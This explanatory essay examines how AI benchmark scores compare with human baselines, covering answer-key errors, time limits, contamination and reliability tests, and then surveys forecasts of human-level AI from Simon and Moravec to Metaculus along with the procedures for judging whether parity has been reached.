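| A mathematician who solves every mathematics problem | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 48.4% |
| A panel of specialists, each answering only in their own field | 90%, as quoted |

The first three rows are calculations rather than test results. They assume that each person can only guess outside their own subject, that the specialist gets 90% within it, and that multiple-choice questions have five options. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* reports that 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and mathematics makes up about 41% of the exam. Real people would know something about neighbouring subjects, but Gemini 3 probably still outscored any individual alive, though it got only about half the panel's score.

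The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with the errors in the exam's answer key. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. A chemist who answered everything correctly could therefore score as low as 71%, and to reach 90% she would have to give many of the same wrong answers as the key.

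### What time, pay and tools do to a baseline

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether people or models performed better, including claims of superhuman performance.

A human baseline may be low only because the people tested had little reason to try. Someone paid a flat fee per question earns more by hurrying. GPQA paid specialists bonuses for right answers, which gave them a reason to work through hard problems.

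Changing the time limit can reverse the result. In 2024 METR gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long out of date, but the experiment shows why a human baseline is of little use without its time limit.

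*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, took more care than most studies over its human comparison. It recruited 24 people with relevant experience, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the machine. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

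The baseline for each task is the best human attempt, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's. If two experts attempted a task, a machine exactly as good as they are would beat the better one only a third of the time. Testing more experts would raise the baseline further, even if none of them improved. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the top scorer in their proposed sample of adults, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to calculate.

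Many researchers save money by reusing human results from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026) compares AI agents with people on psychology experiments, using 31 baselines. The researchers calculated 24 from the original participants' data and three from published statistics, and set the other four themselves. No people had yet taken the new versions of the tasks. In the visual recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the original study's photographs, so the baseline is likely lower than what people would score on them, which would make the agents look better than they should. The researchers plan to collect human results on all ten tasks.

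Hundreds of thousands of people take South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, under strict conditions. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes how a reporter gave the new papers to three AI services in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly, by its own estimate in less than five minutes. Students have 100 minutes for mathematics and answer only 30 of the 46 questions, because they choose one of three electives.

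Claude checked two of its answers by running a computer program, which no student can do. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 of the 74 right. It left two blank because it could not recover a chart and a graph from the PDF files, so those two lost marks are weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The free version of ChatGPT answered only 32 of the mathematics questions correctly and marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. The newspaper warned that the timings, settings and tools differed too much for a controlled ranking.

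### Training for the test

The CSAT papers were especially useful because the models had almost certainly not trained on them. People discuss older questions in forums and reword them in study guides, so deleting exact copies from the training data does not remove all the contamination.

Researchers can estimate how much memorisation inflates a score by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The strongest models did about equally well on both, so an old test does not always give an inflated score.

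Training on similar questions, which may have raised scores on the ARC puzzles, is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in an economy tend to break down once the authorities use them to control it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

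The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for Turing's test. He wanted questions that a program could not evade by joking or changing the subject. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the test-taker has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar does not help, so Levesque expected that a machine would need world knowledge and some ability to reason with it.

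The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar sentences had reached about 90%, close to the human level. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Ernest Davis, who had helped develop the challenge, and several colleagues later accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense. Word associations can settle some of the sentences. In "The lions ate the zebras because they were predators", a program can link "they" to the lions simply because "predator" appears more often near "lion" than near "zebra". This objection is weaker against today's models, which can usually also explain their answers, but the test did not establish what Levesque had hoped it would.

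Programming benchmarks can mark correct answers wrong, even though code can be checked by running it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes a problem if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is roughly 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired everything properly might score no more than 84%.

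OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct repairs. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

Problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath can take professional mathematicians hours or days, so few people can check the answers. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. The best score on that tier was about 5% in July 2025, before the corrections. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

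A test with a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing, which is harder to notice than an error in the key. Nearly half of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of construct validity. They give the example of questions borrowed from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A person who scores well could probably cope with awkward numbers given more time, but a language model that scores well may solve such a problem and then fail at long multiplication. The same score therefore supports a conclusion about people that it does not support about models, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

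### Right once and right every time

Google DeepMind released its reliability benchmark on 24 November 2026. Google explains in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that it wanted to know whether models could solve easy everyday tasks, and slight variations on them, every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

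In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with simple mistakes by AI models that people had posted on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable by common sense, and surprising for an advanced model to fail. The final set has 136 families, each made up of a question and three variants that need the same skill.

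To get credit for a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 answers. The five best of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% of families under the stricter rule. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% of families. The weakest model got credit for 18.6% of families, though it had solved nearly all of them at least once.

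Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, according to Rojas, so the models were about twice as likely to answer an image prompt wrongly as a text prompt. Kelly and colleagues found that letting the models reason longer helped much less with images than with text.

People did less well on the benchmark than its name suggests. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that four people tried the original question of each family, and that every question in the final set had at least three correct answers. Their average was 90.8%, seven points below Astra's single-attempt score. If all four answered every question, then exactly one person was wrong on each of about 37% of the questions.

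The selection favoured people in two ways. It removed questions that two or more of the four people had missed, and it kept only questions that a model had got wrong. Astra still did better than the people on single attempts. It had an advantage over the five models used for the selection in May and June, because models have improved a good deal since then. The people may also have been careless, as people often are with dull questions.

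Neither Google's announcement nor Faisal's article gives a human score under the 16-answer rule. A person with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right only 21% of the time if her mistakes were independent, but about 91% of the time if they all fell within the same few families. Astra would score 70% if its mistakes were independent. It actually scores 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, which an employer could learn to avoid. But the results don't show that Astra is less dependable than a person, because nobody has reported how dependable people are on the same measure.

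### How far human exams share these faults

A defender of benchmarks can reply that ordinary exams suffer from nearly all of this. Students practise on old papers, and teachers coach them for the questions likely to come up. Examiners make mistakes. In December 2021 a Seoul court threw out the official answer to a biology question in the CSAT, and the institute that runs the exam had to give every candidate the mark. People sleep badly the night before and do worse than they should. Universities still use exam results because a flawed test can predict who will do well.

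The reply is a good argument against discarding benchmarks altogether, since even a flawed benchmark can show which of two models is stronger. It gives much less support to the claim that a model's score means the same as a person's. Chollet's point about skill applies here too, since a student who practises on past exam papers usually learns much of the subject by doing so, while a model may gain little it can use elsewhere.

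Different people make different mistakes, so one person can often catch a colleague's. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a weaker check. Universities can also follow up the students they admit and learn how well a given mark predicted their later performance, but developers usually replace a model before anyone could collect that kind of record.

### Remedies and what they cost

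The most common remedy for contamination is to keep questions private. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the First Exam's prompts and withheld the other 432. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for comparison, because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably trained on them.

However, secrecy makes wrong answers harder to find. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public, and it then released a smaller set of vetted questions. Most of FrontierMath is private, so outside mathematicians had little chance to find its errors. An independent auditor with access to the private questions, as Burnell and colleagues propose, could help, though readers would have to trust the auditor.

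Fresh questions avoid both difficulties for a while. Google is running a contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This should keep the First Exam hard, but scores from different years won't be directly comparable. Selecting questions because machines fail them also brings back the CAPTCHA problem. The new CSAT paper each November avoids that problem because its examiners choose the questions for students.

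Better reporting would take less effort than any of these. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people set the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe the conditions and resources the people had, and any differences from the machine's test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences among them, many of which the developers could probably remove by copying one another's best practices.

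## Early forecasts that machines would match people by about 2030

Researchers were forecasting when machines would match people long before they had human baselines to check the forecasts against. Turing tied his forecast for 2000 to a particular game, but most of his successors named a date without saying what would count as a match. The best-known dates near 2030 came from calculations about the price of computers.

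### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

The founders of AI have a reputation for wild optimism, which Muehlhauser (2016) checked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by reading many of their forecasts in the original. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that there were already machines that could think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle "will be coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." He gave no year for that. He expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

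In 1960 Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But in economics a person can have a comparative advantage at a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is bigger at other jobs. Simon's caveat was about which jobs employers would find worth automating. His forecast of what machines could do by 1980 was wrong. The forecast didn't require a single general intelligence, though, since a different machine could have done each job, as in Nilsson's employment test.

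Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. In 1967 he was more confident, and expected that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of building AI.

The forecast with the shortest deadline may not be Minsky's. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it when he saw the article, and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Darrach was careless. He misspelled the name of the robot in his article, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight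 corridor. Minsky's denial doesn't prove that he was cautious in 1970, but his published words are better evidence of what he thought than Darrach's article.

Other pioneers changed their dates or gave very wide ranges. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be working on the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he was expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that success would take between five and 500 years.

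### The poll of 1972

A poll is better evidence of what most researchers believed than a collection of famous remarks. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran it himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer than 50.

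Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and puts their median answer at 50 years, or 2022. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, these scientists don't look especially optimistic, because most later surveys had medians of only 30 to 40 years.

The median forecast in the poll was that machines would reach the adult human level by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Few people would say ChatGPT had reached that level, but the poll didn't specify a test that could settle the question.

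### How Moravec got from the retina to 2030

Hans Moravec based his forecasts on a calculation that others could check. As a student of McCarthy's in the early 1970s, he found the laboratory's computer far too slow for even simple vision in real time. McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked only ideas, or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he disagreed and tried to work out how much computing power would match a brain.

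He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and programmers had already written software that did a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the calculation has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
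3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the requirement at 10 trillion. He scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

The other half of the argument was the falling price of computing. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

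The best desktop computers at the end of the 1990s could carry out about a billion instructions a second, which was 100,000 times too slow to match the brain. Since 2<sup>16.6</sup> is about 100,000, closing that gap would take 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each. In a simple model of his argument, Moravec assumed a computer that was a million times too slow, which adds 3.3 doublings. The table shows when each machine's successors would match the brain if computing power kept doubling at the stated rate.

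| Starting point | Doublings needed | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion instructions a second in 1999 | 16.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
| 100 million instructions a second in 1998 | 19.9 | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |

It was therefore reasonable to infer a date in the 2020s from the trend, but the date depended on the doubling time. Later accounts also differ on which price went with which date, and Moravec's recollection of his 1988 forecast differs from the book.

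| Source | Instructions a second | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| Moravec's 2004 account of the 1988 forecast | 10 trillion | $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec's 1998 paper | 100 trillion | $1,000 | The 2020s |
| Moravec's 2004 account of the 1990s update | 100 trillion | $1,000 | About 2030 |

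The requirement rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, yet the date for a $1,000 machine hardly moved, because prices had started to fall faster.

All these dates are for hardware, and Moravec expected human-level ability to come later. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes generations of robots that would first move about and handle objects, then learn, then imagine the results of their actions. Robots with most human abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040, and robots that could replace people in every essential task would arrive after 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec likewise expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Anyone who cites him for human-level AI by 2030 is probably using his date for the hardware.

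### Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast a different event, the creation of intelligence greater than a human's. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising for thirty years that success was thirty years away.

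Vinge's forecast could come true without any machine that matched a person, so a test of the machine alone would not settle whether he was right. Besides intelligent computers, he counted networks that "wake up" together with their users, people closely linked to computers, and biologically improved human brains. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

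Vinge based his range on the trend in hardware, as Moravec had. He expected so many false starts in software that intelligent machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

Ray Kurzweil forecast when a machine would pass Turing's test. Later accounts usually say that his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, put the date at around 2020. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2029, and he has kept to that year since, including in his bet with Mitchell Kapor. He estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 20,000 trillion calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but he still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020, and he allowed the remaining years for the software.

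Kurzweil's other forecasts provide some evidence of how far to trust him. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in his 1999 book, and found his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

The agreement between the three men is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all extrapolating the same trend. Vinge cited Moravec's estimate and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted it too. Muehlhauser describes a database of published forecasts with only three entries from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on comparing computers with the brain.

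### Whether enough hardware was enough

A hardware forecast can predict when machines will match people only if programmers can produce that ability soon after they get the hardware. Armstrong and colleagues argue that planners can predict steady work, which they call "grind", fairly well, but not insight. Progress in chip-making was mostly grind. If AI needed insight, forecasting it would be more like forecasting when someone will prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

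The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not necessarily fix. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's argument implied that funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

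Moravec answered with a model in which 1,000 researchers on ordinary computers would succeed in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have powerful enough machines in year 14, but he admitted that ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. He still thought computing power set the pace under normal conditions, but he had conceded that the work also takes people and experiments, which his price curve did not include.

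In the same commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He estimated from the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex that matching the brain would take 100 times as many instructions as Moravec thought. A hundredfold error delays the date by only 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought computers might be ten billion times too weak, which would have meant 33 doublings, or 50 years. Vinge thought progress in hardware might stop before then.

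Moravec tried to check his estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and could have explained a tenth or a hundredth in the same way. Later chess programs also showed that better methods can greatly reduce the computing power needed. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

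Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well for processing speed. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, and can do about 105 trillion calculations a second. That price excludes the computer the card needs, and a calculation is not exactly the same unit as Moravec's instruction. The card falls far short on memory. Moravec estimated that the brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times as much as the card's 32 gigabytes.

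Faster hardware did not by itself produce human-level intelligence. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005, but nobody made it think like a person. Moravec could reply that, as he had predicted, AI researchers had no access to such machines. But a $1,000 machine doesn't provide human-level intelligence today either, and the leading models run in data centres.

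Learning also took far more computation than Moravec's figure for the brain suggests. A brain running at 100 trillion instructions a second would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> instructions in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, roughly 200 times as many. Hendrycks and colleagues gave that model an AGI score of only 27%. Moravec had partly foreseen this, since he expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot.

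Hanson's objection about knowledge proved partly right. Language models got much of their knowledge from text that people had put on the internet, and the amount of that text grew for reasons unrelated to Moravec's curve. But learning from it took enormous computing power, so Moravec was partly right too. He was less accurate about the order of events. He expected machines to master seeing and moving before reasoning, but models now do well on graduate-level science exams, while most homes still lack the general-purpose robots he expected by 2010.

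### Studies of past forecasts

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In 2012, to test claims like this, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. According to the post *AI timeline predictions*, he took the midpoint of any range and made no correction for forecasts of superhuman machines. That method would turn Vinge's range into a forecast he never made, of human-level AI in 2017.

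More than a third of the forecasts predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were made, and forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The forecasts did not converge, and their standard deviation was 26 years even without those beyond 2100. There was also little support for another joke, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only six of the 37 forecasts checked for this fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

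The most quoted result, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the forecast. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that others could find the mistake because the data were public. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim.

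Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the difference between the two groups of researchers is consistent with people being more likely to work on AGI if they think it is close.

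People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to publish a date. No forecast in the database made before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away, yet 42% of the scientists in the 1972 poll expected it to take longer than that. Muehlhauser also found little variety among the forecasters. In an edited version of the database, about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews.

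Muehlhauser concluded that the field had not always been overoptimistic. Hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. Senior researchers at a 1984 panel warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

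Many people were sceptical even in the early years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks like translation might need a different type of computer. When McCarthy challenged a sceptical lecture by John Pierce of Bell Labs that year, Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right. The failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little help in judging whether a forecast made today, with different methods and evidence, is too early or too late.

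### What forecasters say now

The dates forecasters give now depend heavily on how general AI is defined. On 26 July 2026, the forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The definitions probably account for most of the four-year gap, since the second question also requires, for example, that the system can assemble a model car.

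The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

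Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If one person had given both median answers, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The chance would therefore reach 50% only after 2050.

Different groups of people answered the Metaculus and institute questions, so part of the gap between the forecasts may come from who was asked and not from the definitions. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Still, its definition is demanding enough to explain a long delay. One Useful Thing, whose standard is limited to most intellectual work on a computer, judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met it. A model could meet that standard and still fail the institute's because of a single occupation.

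## Who decides that parity has been reached

Even a forecast with a precise definition needs someone to judge whether it has come true. No organisation has the authority to ratify claims about machine intelligence, as a federation does for world records in athletics. A government institute, a benchmarking council, two men with a bet, a forecasting website and two companies with a contract have each set up their own procedure.

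### A standards institute and a proposed standard

The obvious body to set a standard would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In 2000 it began a series of workshops on intelligent systems, with sponsors including NASA and the military research agency DARPA. According to NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* (2010), the first was meant to cover how to measure performance, how to evaluate intelligence, and how the two correspond.

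Evans and Messina, who both worked at NIST, argued in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems* that "no single overarching and generic intelligence test will suffice." They reasoned that intelligent systems do very different jobs, such as adjusting factory machines and driving unmanned vehicles, and draw on several disciplines that did not share a vocabulary. "Complexity," for example, could mean non-linear behaviour in one field and the need for computing power in another. They also advised against spending much time on measures modelled on people, because researchers still disagreed about how to measure human intelligence.

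These reasons show that a single score would be of little use to someone buying a factory robot, but not that such a score is impossible. Evans and Messina were concerned that, without shared measures, sponsors could not tell whether research had met their requirements, and research teams kept rebuilding components that other teams already had. They also worried that developers would tailor their systems to a standard testbed, though without one it was hard to see how anyone could reproduce a result.

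The series became more practical over time. Madhavan and Messina report in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop* that by the sixth workshop, a recurring theme was NASA's nine-level scale for judging how close a technology is to ordinary use. The US Army's research laboratory had applied this scale to an unmanned vehicle's navigation system. The laboratory sent the vehicle on 646 missions covering about 560 kilometres and recorded how far and how long it drove by itself.

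NIST was also working on standards for rescue robots, at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Search-and-rescue teams tried out robots at fire training academies, which helped a subcommittee of the standards organisation ASTM International refine its draft test methods. ASTM has since published methods for tasks such as crossing gaps and climbing stairs. The workshops therefore did contribute to agreed standards, but for particular jobs. Rescue teams knew what they needed a robot to do, while people who ask whether machines have matched human intelligence don't share a specific job they need done.

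In August 2024 BenchCouncil, an international benchmarking organisation, published a more general specification called AISys-IQ, which it labelled a proposed standard (BenchCouncil, 2024). The Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and QiYuan Lab maintain it. AISys-IQ covers systems that do one task (such as classifying images), systems that run a whole industrial application (such as a search engine), and general systems like ChatGPT. The people who want the evaluation choose whether to count average or worst-case performance, and set the weights that turn the results into an "IQ".

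Suppose a model scores 90 on average and 40 in the worst case. A company that weights the two equally would give it 65, while a hospital that counts only the worst case would give it 40. Each score may help the buyer who chose the weights, but people who disagree about whether a machine has reached human level would probably disagree about the weights too. No leading developer is known to report an AISys-IQ for its models.

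### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

People who disagree can also settle on a procedure before they know which side it will favour. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Mitchell Kapor betting that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Ray Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

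Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled in details that Turing had left open:

1. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human foils, who are people the judges do not know.
2. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and the three foils, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge says whether each of the four is a human or a machine, then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

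To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the foils. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 4, for example, its median is 3, and at least two foils must have medians of 3 or lower.

The ranking condition is hard to meet even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the four apart, and so ranked them at random and called the lowest one the machine, the computer would meet both conditions in only about 56% of trials, as would a real person in its place. The rules call for at least three trials but do not say how many the computer has to pass, so the committee will have to decide this before the final test. A perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one trial out of three, but only an 18% chance of passing all three.

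To make the committee acceptable to both sides, each of the two men takes a seat or names someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. They can change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable. One rule may already need changing. It bars anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this could exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot.

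Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open, and no official test is known to have taken place. Only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts, according to the forecasting market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, so headlines such as *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) do not affect the bet. Jones and Bergen's longest games gave the interrogator 15 minutes to question two witnesses, while Kurzweil's rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

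Kurzweil has already rejected one claim that would have helped him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The agreed rules would have excluded that contest anyway, so he lost nothing by rejecting the claim, but they did give both men the same reason to ignore it.

A verdict in 2029 will decide where the money from Kurzweil and Kapor's bet goes. Under Kurzweil's rules, a pass counts as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, but only he and Kapor agreed to those rules, and a pass would give someone persuaded by Searle or French no reason to change their mind.

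### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting website Metaculus judges whether a forecast came true by its *resolution criteria*, which are public rules fixed in advance. Both of its main AGI questions require one unified system to meet every criterion, so a bundle of separate programs would not count.

The questions use different groups of people as the standard. The question about "weakly general" AI, as reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), requires that a typical college-educated person could easily complete every task. The stronger question, as copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires that at least some people be able to complete each task. The last column of the table is a judgement based on public results, because Metaculus had not declared either question settled by the latest available count.

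| Question | What the system must do | Apparent position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner contest's silver medal | Probably able to, but the contest ended in 2019 |
| Weaker | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences | Met |
| Weaker | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Score met, training condition doubtful |
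| Weaker | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration known |
| Stronger | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it | No such trial known |
| Stronger | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware | No demonstration known |
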